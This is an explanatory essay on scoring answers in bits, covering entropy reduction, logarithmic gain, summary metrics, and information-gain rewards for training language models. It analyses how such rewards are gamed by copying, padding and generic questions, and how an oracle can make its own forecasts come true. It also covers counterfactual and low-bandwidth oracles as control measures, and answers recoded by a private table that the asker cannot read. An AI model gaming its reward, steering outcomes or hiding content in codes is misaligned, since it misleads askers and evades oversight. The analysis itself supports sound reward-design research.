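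An honest oracle that confirms what the asker already suspects scores very little. The linguists Warstadt and Agha show this with a horse race in *Testing Bayesian measures of relevance in discourse*. Admiral starts with an 80% chance of winning. The announcement "Admiral wins!" raises this to 100%, a divergence of only 0.32 bits. A report that the rival, Barney, has taken a 50-metre lead cuts Admiral's chance to 20%, a divergence of 1.2 bits. The complete and final answer therefore scores about a quarter as much as the report of a lead that Barney could lose on the next lap.

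### How much uncertainty the answer removes

Limiting the score to the target deals with the flips. van Rooy, in *Utility, informativity and protocols*, measures the value of an answer by how much it reduces the entropy of the question. He credits the measure to the statistician Dennis Lindley, who used it in 1956 for the results of experiments. For a target X and an answer a,

entropy reduction = H(X) − H(X|a),

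where H(X|a) is here the entropy of X after that particular answer. The record of flips and the copy of the question both leave the asker with the original 3 bits of uncertainty, so they score 0. "Box 6" leaves the 93% asker with 0.56 bits and scores 2.44. In the horse race, the announcement that Admiral has won now scores 0.72 bits, while the report of Barney's lead scores zero, because an 80/20 split and a 20/80 split are equally uncertain. An oracle that keeps reversing itself also earns nothing for each reversal.

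False answers score as well as before. For an asker who starts with equal probabilities, entropy reduction equals belief change over the boxes, so the false answer "Box 3" also scores 2.44 bits. Any answer that leaves this asker certain scores 3 bits, the maximum. If the asker fully trusts the oracle, an oracle that says "Box 1" every time ties with one that always tells the truth. If the asker has heard a rumour about box 3 and is readier to believe it than the truth, "Box 3" scores higher than the true answer.

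The measure also penalises useful corrections. If an asker is 99% sure that the coin is in box 3 and divides the last 1% equally among the other boxes, their uncertainty is only 0.11 bits. The true answer "Not box 3" leaves seven equally likely boxes, or 2.81 bits, so its entropy reduction is −2.70 bits, which is worse than the score of 0 for saying nothing.

As van Rooy notes, the average score over all answers is the mutual information between answer and target, so it is never negative. This doesn't rule out the oracle that always says "Box 1", because the average assumes that each answer is true when given and is given as often as the asker expects. An oracle that chooses its answers to raise the score breaks that assumption, but the asker still updates as if it held.

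Warstadt and Agha tested whether either measure matches people's sense of a helpful answer. They wrote 150 short dialogues, each with some background, a yes-or-no question and an answer. Some participants estimated the probability of "yes" before seeing the answer, some estimated it afterwards, and others rated how helpful the answer was. The researchers dropped 32 dialogues on which participants disagreed too widely. In the rest, the rank correlation with helpfulness was 0.37 for a rescaled version of the divergence, 0.34 for entropy reduction and 0.57 for the final probability of "yes" alone. The design favoured the final probability, since all the answers were meant to make "yes" more likely or leave its probability unchanged.

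The individual dialogues explain the failures. In one, a burglar who has reason to think a family is on holiday asks whether anyone is in the house. The reply "I heard voices coming from inside" raised the chance that someone was there from 12% to 60%. Participants rated it 0.96 out of 1 for helpfulness, although its entropy reduction was −0.43 bits. In another, confirmation that a friend had got a part in the school musical raised the chance of that only from 71% to 99%, yet participants gave it a perfect rating. The study provides little evidence about lies, because participants had no separate way to learn whether the answers were true.

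### How much probability the truth gains

The defect that belief change and entropy reduction share is that neither formula contains the true answer. The logarithmic gain puts it in. If x* is the true value of the target and a is the answer,

gain = log₂ p(x*|a) − log₂ p(x*).

The score is the number of bits by which the answer makes the truth less surprising to the asker. For the 93% asker, "Box 6" raises the probability of the true box from 12.5% to 93% and scores log₂(0.93/0.125) ≈ +2.90 bits. "Box 3" lowers it to 1% and scores log₂(0.01/0.125) ≈ −3.64 bits.

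The table gives the results, in bits, for all the scores. After hearing "One of boxes 5 to 8", the same asker gives those four boxes a combined probability of 96%.

| Output | Surprisal | Belief change, over everything | Entropy reduction, over the boxes | Logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Box 6" | 3 | 2.44 | 2.44 | +2.90 |
| "One of boxes 5 to 8" | 1 | 0.76 | 0.76 | +0.94 |
| "Box 3" | 3 | 2.44 | 2.44 | −3.64 |
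| The question repeated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The record of flips | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| "Box 6" and the record of flips | 1,003 | 1,002.44 | 2.44 | +2.90 |

The correction that entropy reduction penalised now scores highly. For the asker who was 99% sure of box 3, "Not box 3" multiplies the probability of the true box by 100, a gain of 6.64 bits. Reversing the asker's beliefs back and forth earns nothing extra over a conversation, because the intermediate probabilities cancel when the gains from successive messages are added, leaving log₂ of the ratio of the truth's final probability to its original one.

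Averaging the gain brings back mutual information, this time with a guarantee. Suppose the oracle really does name the true box 93% of the time and each wrong box 1% of the time, as the asker assumes. The average gain is 0.93 × 2.895 − 0.07 × 3.644 ≈ 2.44 bits. In general, if the asker's starting probabilities are accurate and the asker updates correctly,

average gain = Σ p(x,a) log₂ (p(x|a)/p(x)) = I(X;A).

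An asker who misjudges the oracle gets less. If r(x|a) is the probability the asker actually ends up with and p(x|a) is the correct one, then

average gain = I(X;A) − the average of D(p(·|a)‖r(·|a)).

If the oracle is right only half the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other seven boxes, but the asker still assumes it is right 93% of the time, its answers carry 0.60 bits of information about the target. The asker's misplaced trust subtracts 0.97 bits, so the average gain is −0.37 bits. With this asker, the oracle has to be right about 56% of the time before the average gain becomes positive.

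### Why the logarithm

Van Rooy explains the choice of a logarithm with a weather forecaster. People complain more about a storm that nobody predicted than about a predicted storm that never came, so a forecaster who wants to avoid complaints will overstate the chance of rain. The employer needs a proper scoring rule, so that honest probabilities earn the most on average, and the logarithm provides one. If the forecaster believes p and announces r, the expected reward is Σ p(x) log₂ r(x). Compared with announcing p, the forecaster loses

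Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x)/r(x)) = D(p‖r).

This loss is never negative. Since ln t ≤ t − 1 for every positive t,

Σ p(x) ln (r(x)/p(x)) ≤ Σ p(x) (r(x)/p(x) − 1) = Σ r(x) − Σ p(x) = 0,

with equality only when r = p. Any dishonest announcement therefore lowers the expected reward.

If the logarithm is dropped and the reward is just the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, honesty no longer maximizes the expected reward. A forecaster who thinks rain is 60% likely expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 from an honest announcement and 0.60 from claiming that rain is certain. According to van Rooy, the statistician José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, when the target has more than two possible values, the logarithm is essentially the only reward that encourages honesty and depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome. Any such reward must have the form A log r(x) + B(x), where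 A is positive and B(x) is a constant for each outcome.

For an oracle, the announced probabilities are the ones that the asker holds after reading the answer. An oracle that is unsure does best, on average, by giving the asker exactly its own degree of confidence. This solves the problem of the oracle that answered "undetermined" to a question about an election because it was only 98% sure. With two evenly matched candidates and an asker who takes the figure at face value, "98% likely to be the first candidate" has an expected gain of

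0.98 × log₂(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 × log₂(0.02/0.5) ≈ 0.86 bits,

while "undetermined" gains 0. Claiming complete certainty would be disastrous, because a 2% chance of leaving the asker with zero probability on the truth has an expected cost of infinity.

### What the asker does with the answer

All these scores count every bit about the target as equally valuable, but an asker usually wants to do something with the answer. In an example that van Rooy, in *Utility of Mention-Some Questions*, gives, the asker must choose one of three actions without knowing which of three equally likely states the world is in. The payoffs are:

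| State | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| v | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| w | 1 | 4 | 4 |

With no further information, the best choice is action 2, which has an expected payoff of 3. If the asker learns that the state is v, action 2 is still best, so the answer has a value of 0. If the asker learns only that the state is u or w, the expected payoff of action 2 falls to 1 and that of action 1 rises to 2.5, so the answer is worth the 1.5 gained by switching. Scored in bits, however, "the state is v" ranks higher, because it removes 1.58 bits of uncertainty while "u or w" removes 0.58.

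Information scores are a special case of this approach. Suppose the asker's only decision is which probabilities to announce, and the logarithmic rule sets the payoff. Van Rooy shows that the value of switching to a new announcement is then the Kullback–Leibler divergence. He also considers a second definition of value, the asker's best expected payoff after the answer minus the best before it. In the announcement problem this gives entropy reduction. The two definitions have the same average, which is again the mutual information.

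Benz (2004), in *Questions, Plans, and the Utility of Answers*, argues that both definitions select bad answers because they measure value by what the asker expects. In one example, someone asks an expert where to buy an Italian newspaper, and both know that the chance of finding one is 2/3 at the station and 1/3 at a place called the Palace. If both places have the paper, the definition that counts changes of plan assigns value only to "at the Palace", since the asker was going to the station anyway. Comparing expectations before and after the answer fixes this case, but Benz summarizes the resulting advice as "Increase the hopes of the inquirer as much as you can!" This comparison assigns no value to "There are none at the station", which lowers the asker's hopes but may save a wasted trip.

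In Benz's most damaging example, the asker wants an Italian newspaper, but a strike has disrupted deliveries. The station is slightly more likely than the Palace to have one. The expert learns that the Palace has received British newspapers but no Italian ones, and so can truthfully say that it has received foreign newspapers. Because a shop that has received foreign newspapers is, in general, much more likely to have Italian ones, this answer raises the asker's expectations the most. It therefore gets the highest score, even though it sends the asker to a shop without the paper.

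The logarithmic gain doesn't reward this trick. If an answer that is true word for word raises the asker's probability that the Palace has an Italian paper from 50% to 80%, when in fact it has none, the probability of the truth falls from 50% to 20%. The answer scores +0.28 bits by entropy reduction, but log₂(0.2/0.5) ≈ −1.32 bits by logarithmic gain. The negative score is what one would want here, because the answer misled the asker.

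Benz's remedy is to work backwards from the action. The expert takes each answer they believe, predicts what the asker would do after hearing it, and judges that action by the expert's own knowledge. Suppose the expert knows only that a man called van den Berg delivered the papers this morning and that the asker can work out from this which shop has them. The expert can't work out from the name where to go, but the name is still the best answer available.

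A builder who uses Benz's rule needs to know the payoffs of the asker's actions. Those payoffs are part of the description of human values that a score in bits was supposed to make unnecessary. The rule can also leave many answers tied. For example, an asker who needs only one shop benefits as much from "at the station" as from a complete list of shops.

### Trading truth against content

Philosophers of science had already looked for a score that rewards both truth and content. In 1960 Carl Hempel proposed that accepting a hypothesis should add its content to the score if it is true and subtract the same amount if it is false. If p is the hypothesis's probability and c its content, the expected score is c(2p − 1), which is positive whenever the hypothesis is more likely than not. The true answer "Box 6" scores 0.875, the false answer "Box 3" scores −0.875 and a contradiction scores −1. But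 because content counts even when it is irrelevant to the question, a true record of 1,000 coin flips scores almost exactly 1, which is higher than the score for "Box 6".

Isaac Levi, in *Gambling with Truth* (1967), counted only content that bears on the question. His rule sets the expected value of an answer at its probability minus q times the fraction of possible answers it leaves open. The number q sets how much risk of error the inquirer will accept for a more specific answer. Because q is at most 1, every true answer scores higher than every false one. An oracle that is 93% sure the coin is in box 6 expects 0.93 − q/8 from naming that box and 1 − q from saying only that the coin is in one of the eight boxes, so it names the box if q is above 0.08.

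Kevin Dorst and Matthew Mandelkern proposed a similar trade-off in *Good Guesses* to explain how people guess. A false guess scores zero, and a true one scores J raised to the power of the fraction of possible answers it rules out, where J is at least 1. A higher J favours bolder guesses. The flips have no effect under either rule, but somebody has to choose q or J. The logarithmic gain has no such setting, because an oracle can report its confidence instead of committing to one answer.

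### A known answer and free junk

Like the scoring rule for share prices, the logarithmic gain requires someone to find out the true answer, x*. Belief change and entropy reduction need only the asker's probabilities, so they are easier to use but can't detect a believable falsehood. A builder can train the oracle on questions with known answers, and some training methods do this by computing a reward from the probability that a model gives to a reference answer. But people would most like to ask an oracle questions that nobody can yet answer, and for those there is no known x* to put in the formula. Some questions, such as why a bridge fell down, also lack an agreed list of possible answers to which the asker could assign probabilities.

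Adding irrelevant material also doesn't lower the score. Let J be any text that has no bearing on the target once the asker has read the answer a. Then p(x*|a,J) = p(x*|a), so the answer with J attached has the same gain as the answer alone. "Box 6" followed by 1,000 coin flips scores +2.90 bits, the same as "Box 6", and the score doesn't change if the flips come before the answer or on both sides of it. J could also be a list of false claims about other subjects, since the score covers only the asker's beliefs about the boxes. The formula assumes that the asker reads everything and updates on all of it, however long that takes.

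## What wins when an answer is scored by what it helps a reader predict?

The logarithmic gain doesn't require the reader to be the asker, or the thing predicted to be the answer to a question. If a reader gives some text or event T a probability p(T), and p(T|a) after reading an output a, then

gain = log₂ p(T|a) − log₂ p(T).

A language model is a convenient reader because it gives a probability to any text. The builder of the score doesn't have to ask people how their beliefs have changed or list the possible answers in advance. For example, T could be the investigators' report when the answer being scored explains why a bridge collapsed.

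Since no probability exceeds 1, the gain can't exceed −log₂ p(T), the surprisal of T before the reader sees the output. An output that contains T reaches this maximum if the reader then assigns T a probability of 1. When T is "Box 6", such an output is the correct answer. Copying T is a degenerate optimum only if people wanted something else, such as a summary of T. It is also possible only if the writer knows T.

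### Rebuilding a document from its summary

The writer of a summary always knows T, because T is the document. In 1998 Hovy and Lin proposed testing summaries with the Shannon game, in which three people try to guess a document letter by letter. One sees the document, one sees only the summary, and one sees neither. If the summary's reader needs fewer guesses, the summary must be conveying more of the document. In a small trial, the number of guesses differed by about an order of magnitude from each of the three players to the next, but guessing without help sometimes took over three hours.

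Vasilyev, Dharnidharka and Bohannon (2020), in *Fill in the BLANC*, replaced the people with BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Their procedure hides about one word in six at a time and works through all the longer words in each sentence. BERT fills the gaps once with the summary in front of the sentence and once with a row of full stops of the same length. The score is

BLANC-help = (S₀₁ − S₁₀) / S,

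where S₀₁ counts the words that BERT gets right only with the summary, S₁₀ counts those it gets right only with the full stops, and S counts all the hidden words. This is a gain in accuracy, a cruder relative of the gain in log-probability. Typical values lie between 0 and 0.3.

A copy of the document contains every hidden word. If BERT fills 40% of the gaps without help and all of them with the copy, the copy scores 0.6, and no summary can do better. Vasilyev and colleagues recognised that copied sentences help unfairly and described a guard that either skips any sentence that also appears in the summary or removes the copy from the summary while scoring that sentence. They left the guard off in most of their experiments. It only catches exact copies, so an output that changes one word in each sentence would get past it and still supply nearly all the hidden words.

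Longer summaries also tend to score higher. On one set of news articles, BLANC-help had a correlation of 0.75 with summary length as a fraction of document length, while human ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with it. Vasilyev and colleagues suggest dividing the score by this fraction when length should not count. The division removes the copy's advantage but favours fragments. In an invented example, the copy scores 0.6, a good summary one-twentieth as long as the document scores 0.1, and a single well-chosen name one five-hundredth as long scores 0.01. The division leaves the copy at 0.6 but raises the summary to 2 and the name to 5.

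Egan, Vasilyev and Bohannon (2021), in *Play the Shannon Game With Language Models*, moved closer to the logarithmic gain. Their usual reader is GPT-2, which predicts each token from the ones before it. Let I(D) be the total surprisal of a document D, and I(D|S) its total surprisal when the model has read a summary S first. They define two scores:

Information Difference = I(D) − I(D|S)

Shannon Score = (I(D) − I(D|S)) / (I(D) − I(D|D)).

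If S = D, the numerator of the Shannon Score equals the denominator, so a copy of the document scores exactly 1. Egan and colleagues give figures for a short news item about a whale's record-breaking migration, from which both scores follow:

| What the model reads first | Surprisal of the document | Information Difference | Shannon Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 580 | 0 | 0 |
| A garbled summary | 540 | 40 | 0.08 |
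| A good one-sentence summary | 482 | 98 | 0.19 |
| The document itself | 52 | 528 | 1 |

The Shannon Score uses a copy of the source text as the standard that a summary should approach. In a sample of 100 news articles, no human-written summary scored above 0.4, so a copy would have beaten all of them.

Both scores do well at comparing summaries that already exist. In that sample, the human summary always scored higher than a version with its words shuffled and a summary of another article. On a benchmark of 17 summarisation systems, the two scores agreed better with expert ratings of relevance and coherence than any other measure. The rank correlation with the relevance ratings was 0.60 for the Shannon Score and 0.66 for the Information Difference.

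Even among these ordinary summaries, the scores tend to be higher for those that copy more. The Information Difference correlated at 0.46 with the average length of the passages a summary copied from the document, while the experts' relevance ratings correlated at only 0.20. For total length, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.21. Egan and colleagues did not train a system to maximise either score, but a related experiment suggests what might happen if someone did. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for the share of its sentences that its sources supported. The copied share of its text rose from 38.8% to 72.8%, and its answers shrank from 74 words to 14.

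The score also depends on which model is used as the reader. With the original GPT as reader, the Shannon Score's correlation with relevance fell from 0.60 to 0.19. Egan and colleagues suspect this is because that model was trained only on books. Larger versions of GPT-2 predicted the documents better, but the improvement was about the same with and without the summary, and their scores correlated no better with relevance. If a reader had memorised the document, no output could improve its predictions, so every output would have an Information Difference of zero.

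### The probability of a reference answer

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a language model writes out its reasoning and a final answer, a program compares the answer with a reference, and training makes responses with matching answers more likely. The comparison is easy for numbers but hard for answers in words, because a program may not recognise that "demand fell" and "a drop in demand" mean the same thing.

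Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, do without the comparison. They cut the final answer off the model's response, put the reference in its place, and record the probability that the model gives to each token of the reference. The reader is the model in training, and it sees the question and its own reasoning. The reward is

reward = max(0, r − r′),

where r is the average probability of the reference's tokens after the reasoning, and r′ is the same average without any reasoning.

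Reasoning that contained the reference would push r close to 1. But the model doesn't see the reference while it writes, so it can include the right answer only by working it out or guessing it. An output that states T has therefore answered the question, not cheated. This protection comes from the builder hiding the reference from the model, not from the formula.

Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities because multiplying them, which is equivalent to adding surprisals, made the reward too sensitive to wording. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.0063 and an average of 0.54. If the first probability is 0.05 instead, which may only reflect a choice between synonyms, the product is five times as large, at 0.0315, but the average rises only to 0.55.

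Averaging has its own weakness, because it can give wrong reasoning a high score, but subtracting r′ helps to correct this. Suppose the reference is "north of the old bridge", and the model has wrongly reasoned that the place is to the south. It gives "north" a probability of 0.01, but the other four words are easy to predict after "north", at 0.95 each, so r is still 0.76. Without any reasoning, the model gives "north" 0.3, so r′ is 0.82. This is higher than r, so the mistaken reasoning gets no reward. Correct reasoning that raises "north" to 0.97 brings r to 0.95 and gets a reward of about 0.13. Reasoning that repeats the question without changing the probabilities also gets no reward. Because the reward can't fall below zero, misleading reasoning scores no lower than useless reasoning.

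This reward encourages overconfidence, as the weather forecaster's reward does without the logarithm. A model that leans towards one of two single-word answers scores best by reasoning as if that answer were certain. This may be acceptable for exam questions, where only the final answer counts, but it would be a serious fault in an oracle that is supposed to convey how sure it is.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 77,000 non-mathematical questions. They compared the trained model with versions trained by other methods, including VeriFree, which another group developed at about the same time. VeriFree uses the probability of the whole reference, provided the reference is shorter than seven tokens, and adds a fine-tuning term. Yu and colleagues reran VeriFree themselves to get its results.

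| Training reward | Average over seven tests (%) | TheoremQA (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 40.9 | 41.4 |
| Rule-based check of the answer | 52.6 | 52.2 |
| Check by a trained verifier model | 52.0 | 52.1 |
| VeriFree | 49.4 | 47.6 |
| Average probability, minus r′ | 53.6 | 55.4 |

The advantage over rule-based checking is small, and on the AIME 2024 mathematics problems rule-based checking did slightly better, at 17.7% against 16.3%. But scoring programs and separate models marked the test answers, not the training reward, so the improvement is evidence that this amount of training did not drive the model to a useless optimum.

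### A teacher who knows the solution

The protection disappears if the writer sees the reference. Suppose a teacher model receives a problem and its solution, writes an explanation, and is scored by how much the explanation raises a student model's log-probability of the solution. If the student reaches the solution in one attempt out of 1,024 without the explanation, the maximum score is 10 bits, and the teacher can get all 10 by pasting the solution into the explanation.

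A penalty can remove this incentive. Let the teacher lose the surprisal of the explanation to a student who has not seen the solution. If p(z) is the probability that the student would write z unaided, the net reward is

log₂ p(s|z) − log₂ p(s) + log₂ p(z) = log₂ p(z|s),

where p(s) is the student's overall chance of reaching the solution. The right-hand side follows from Bayes' rule. It is the logarithm of the probability that a student who reached the solution would have got there by writing z. The best explanation is therefore the one that the student is most likely to have used on its successful attempts.

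Suppose the student would write a certain line of working once in 2,048 attempts, and always reaches the solution afterwards. An explanation with that working gains 10 bits and loses 11, for a net score of −1. If the student states the right solution without any working only once in 65,536 attempts, pasting the solution gains 10 bits and loses 16, for a net of −6. Pasting now scores 5 bits lower than the explanation. It would win again if the student usually reached the solution by stating it outright.

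A full-strength penalty on surprisal also penalizes length, because a long explanation can be worded in so many ways that any particular wording is improbable. Subtracting the wording's surprisal under the teacher corrects for this. A teacher equally likely to write any of 1,000 equivalent explanations would then avoid losing about 10 bits for choosing one of them.

### Rewarding each step of a search

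A system that searches a database or questions a customer takes many steps before it gives an answer. A reward at the end doesn't show which steps helped, so some researchers reward the information gained at each step. Information Gain-based Policy Optimization, for example, scores each step by how much it raises the probability the agent gives to the correct answer. If the gain is logarithmic, a detour earns nothing extra, just as an oracle gains nothing by reversing itself.

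Nobody knows the correct answer when the system is in use, so *MCTS-KBQA* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the question itself as T. The system answers questions from a knowledge base, a large store of linked facts, by looking up names, finding the relations that connect them, and building a query. At each point it tries several possible steps, scores them, and explores the more promising ones further. To score a step, a separate language model, which the researchers did not train for this purpose, reads the record of the search and measures how predictable the question has become. If the search has found a mayor, a city and the relation between them, a question about the mayor of that city should be less surprising.

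This is close to the term p(Q|A) used to rerank chat replies, and it too favours a copy of the question. The writer here knows T and routinely copies from it, since the system's notes paraphrase the question and its search terms repeat names from it. Xiong and colleagues delete the notes and search terms before scoring. They keep the types of the actions taken, the settings that came from earlier database results, and the latest result. They consider scores on the full record invalid because the question would leak into them. They don't report results without the deletions, so we don't know how much the copied text would have distorted the search.

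Deleting it leaves another problem in the formula. The score is an increasing function of

log [PPL(H) / PPL(H,Q)],

where H is the cleaned record, Q is the question, and PPL is perplexity, a measure whose logarithm is the average surprisal per token. Let H have h tokens with an average surprisal of a, and let Q have q tokens with an average surprisal of b after H. The logarithm then equals

a − (ha + qb)/(h + q) = q(a − b)/(h + q).

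A record can raise this score by making the question more predictable, which lowers b, or by being hard to predict itself, which raises a. Suppose a 20-token question has a surprisal of 4 bits per token without help. A useful 80-token record with a = 3 cuts the question's surprisal to 2 bits per token, a true gain of 40 bits, and scores 20 × (3 − 2)/100 = 0.2. An irrelevant 80-token list of identifiers with a = 8 leaves the question at 4 bits per token, for no gain, but scores 20 × (8 − 4)/100 = 0.8. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio omits the length factors and is not a strict estimate of mutual information, and they use it only to rank alternative steps.

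The score works fairly well for that purpose. On CWQ, a set of complex questions, it ranked the best candidate step first 76% of the time, compared with 62% for a language model prompted to judge the steps. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the score with a constant, the system's F1 (a measure that combines completeness and correctness) fell from 70.2 to 58.0 on CWQ, and its accuracy on another set, KQA Pro, fell from 86.4% to 75.6%. But the system draws only five candidate steps at a time, and the records come from real database lookups, so it has little chance of finding the irrelevant list that would score higher.

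### Questions that change the agent's next move

When an agent has to find out what a user wants, the target is in the user's head. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, score a question to the user by how much the reply changes what the agent does next. The agent asks its question, receives feedback, and acts. The reward is the average, over the tokens of that next action, of

log p(token | history, feedback) − log p(token | history, "No information found.").

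The reader is the agent, and T is the agent's own next action. Kong and colleagues prove that the expected reward is the mutual information between the feedback and the next action, given the history, and that an agent needs a minimum amount of this information to succeed. To pick the right one of eight equally likely goals 93% of the time, it needs at least 2.44 bits, the same as for the oracle that names the right box 93% of the time.

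The minimum is necessary but not sufficient. An agent could ask the user for a random ten-digit number and repeat it in its next message. The reply and the action would then share 33 bits, or 3.3 bits per digit, but the agent would know no more about what the user wanted. The agent writes both the question and the text used to score that question, so it has more freedom than a writer whose T is a fixed reference.

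The proof also compares the real feedback with an average over all the feedback the agent might have received, whereas the reward in use compares it with the fixed phrase "No information found." These comparisons can give different results. For example, if a user always replies "OK", the reply carries no information. But suppose the agent goes ahead 80% of the time after "OK" and 20% of the time after the fixed phrase, and otherwise asks again. If each action is a single token, the expected reward is 0.8 × log₂ 4 − 0.2 × log₂ 4 = 1.2 bits. Kong and colleagues replaced the default phrase with other phrases and with random tokens, which changed the average by less than 7%. This suggests that the wording matters little, though every replacement still stood for missing feedback.

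Kong and colleagues worried about a simpler abuse, in which an agent might ask "Could you tell me more?" over and over because long replies are likely to change its next action. In the full method, 58.8% of the tenth of turns with the highest information reward were targeted questions, such as requests for an order number, and 12.4% were generic ones. Targeted questions still earned more than generic ones when the replies were of similar length. The reward correlated only weakly with response length, at 0.16.

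The full method also rewards the agent for completing the task, and it adjusts the balance between the two rewards. The information reward counts most when several attempts at a task have all ended equally well or badly, because the task reward then gives no guidance, and it counts less as the outcomes diverge. The feared abuse stayed rare with this adjustment but began to appear when Kong and colleagues fixed the balance. Generic questions became almost as common as targeted ones among the top turns (31.2% against 32.3%) and scored slightly higher on average. Conversations grew from 10.4 turns to 13.5.

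The information reward did poorly by itself. For one model, the average score over all tasks was 0.455 with both rewards, 0.312 with information alone, and 0.267 before training. For another, it was 0.481 with both and 0.319 with information alone, slightly below the untrained model's 0.326. Putting too much weight on information also hurt performance. In these experiments, information gain seems useful when added to a reward for success, but a poor substitute for it.

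### Answers that make themselves true

So far, T has been either something the output can't alter or the agent's own next action. An oracle that makes predictions can also raise its score by changing the event it predicts.

Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing this month if the oracle says nothing. If the oracle announces that failure is 99% likely, depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails with a probability of 99%. If it announces that survival is 99% likely, depositors stay calm and the bank survives with a probability of 99%. Both forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and the expected logarithmic gains are

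failure: 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.90) ≈ 3.21 bits

survival: 0.99 × log₂(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 × log₂(0.01/0.10) ≈ 0.10 bits.

The oracle scores far higher by ruining the bank. Subtracting the asker's original log-probability doesn't change which answer is best if the oracle can't affect the outcome, but if it can, the subtraction rewards it for bringing about whatever the asker least expected. Without the subtraction, the two announcements tie at −0.08 bits, and both still beat an honest forecast that left the risk at 10%, which would score −0.47 bits. A proper scoring rule encourages an honest report of a given uncertainty, but it also rewards the oracle for removing that uncertainty by influencing the outcome.

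Armstrong and O'Rourke propose a counterfactual oracle to deal with this. In a small random fraction of cases, which they call erasures, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and scores it. In every other case the oracle receives a reward of zero, the operators shut it down, and only then do people read the answer. If S(F,o) is the score for naming o when the outcome is F,

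reward = S(F,o) after an erasure, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle can earn a reward only when its answer is erased and so has no readers to influence. With a proper scoring rule, its best answer is therefore the expected value of F when nobody reads the prediction. In the bank example, the oracle would announce a 10% risk.

In a test of the idea, a small neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would otherwise have earned 6 therefore earned 7.8 when people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero when its predictions were erased before anyone read them, but not when people read them. An oracle scored on the predictions people read could have eliminated the error by predicting 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5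 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate in those cases, but its score gives it no incentive to steer the outcome.

After an erasure, events have to unfold without anyone reading an oracle's answer. If the operators put the same question to a second oracle, the first may predict what happens when people read the second one's answer. An oracle scored this way also learns only from erasures, so if one answer in a hundred is erased, it needs about a hundred questions for every scored answer.

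Erasure does not change S. An oracle gives the same kind of answer whether or not an erasure follows, so if S ignores irrelevant material or gives full marks to a copy, the answers people read will have the same flaws. Erasure also rules out some of the better scores. Measuring the logarithmic gain in the asker's beliefs requires the asker to read the answer, but the only cases that count are those in which the asker must not read it. A model would have to read the answer instead, and it might understand answers that the asker can't.

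Armstrong and O'Rourke also describe a low-bandwidth oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its operators believe are safe, in the extreme case just "yes" and "no". The operators limit the harm an answer can do by estimating how many bits long the shortest dangerous message would be and allowing only shorter ones. Two oracles with 5 bits each can't simply replace one with 10, because two messages that are harmless separately may be dangerous together.

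People read this oracle's answers before the outcome is known, so it can still make them come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke recommend asking only questions where publishing the answer does not change which answer is best. Suppose the oracle must name the share that will rise most next week, and its reward depends only on that share's final rank. Without being named, share A would rise by 5% and share B by 3%. If being named adds 1 percentage point, B can reach only 4%, so the oracle must name A to get full marks. If it adds 4 points, naming B lifts it to 7%, above A, so the oracle can get full marks by naming either.

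The list partly repairs the score, because a copy of the question, a record of coin flips or a coded message can't win if it isn't on the list. But whoever writes the list must already have thought of the useful answer. That is feasible when the answer is one of eight boxes or a few hundred shares, but much harder when it is the reason a bridge fell down.

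## Why can a fully informative answer be unreadable?

A model that reads an answer in the asker's place may be able to decode answers that the asker can't. Some scores measured in bits involve no reader, because they depend only on how often each output occurs with each fact. In both cases, an oracle can get the maximum score for an answer in a code that the asker doesn't understand.

### Recoding leaves the score unchanged

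Let X be the target, Y an answer, and T a reversible rule for rewriting answers. By the data-processing inequality, rewriting can't add information, so I(X;T(Y)) ≤ I(X;Y). But the inverse rule T⁻¹ turns T(Y) back into Y, and it can't add information either:

I(X;Y) = I(X;T⁻¹(T(Y))) ≤ I(X;T(Y)).

The two quantities are therefore equal.

Mutual information stays the same after any reversible change of variables, which is useful to people who study the insides of neural networks. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017) lists this as one of two properties that are very important for such work. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (2025) uses it to check a formula, which must give the same result after such a change. For an answer score the same property is a defect, because the form of an answer determines whether anyone can read it.

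Recoding can change Kolmogorov complexity, but only by about the length of the recoding program. A program that prints y, followed by a program for T, prints T(y). In the other direction, a program that has T(y) and T can try every string in turn until it finds the one that T converts to T(y). So

|K(T(y)) − K(y)| ≤ K(T) + c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on y or T. The same limit applies to K(x|y), the complexity of a fact given the answer. Take a cipher that replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. There are 26! such ciphers, so about 88 bits are enough to specify one. Enciphering a text changes its complexity by at most that amount plus a constant, even if the text is an encyclopedia.

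### A private table for eight boxes

Suppose the oracle renames the boxes by a fixed table that it never shows the asker:

| True box | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box named | 4 | 7 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

When the coin is in box 6, the oracle answers "Box 3". Each output corresponds to exactly one true box, so the output leaves no uncertainty about where the coin is and carries all 3 bits.

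An asker who takes the answer at face value and gives the named box a probability of 93% gives the true box only 1%. That is a logarithmic gain of −3.64 bits, and it happens every time because the table changes every box's number. A more suspicious asker might know that the oracle uses a table but not which one. Of the 8! = 40,320 possible tables, 5,040 rename any given box "Box 3", so this asker learns nothing and all eight boxes remain equally likely.

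| Method of scoring | Plain answers (bits) | Answers by private table (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the target | 3 | 3 |
| Gain for a model that has learned the oracle's usage | 3 | 3 |
| Gain for an asker who takes answers at face value | +2.90 | −3.64 |
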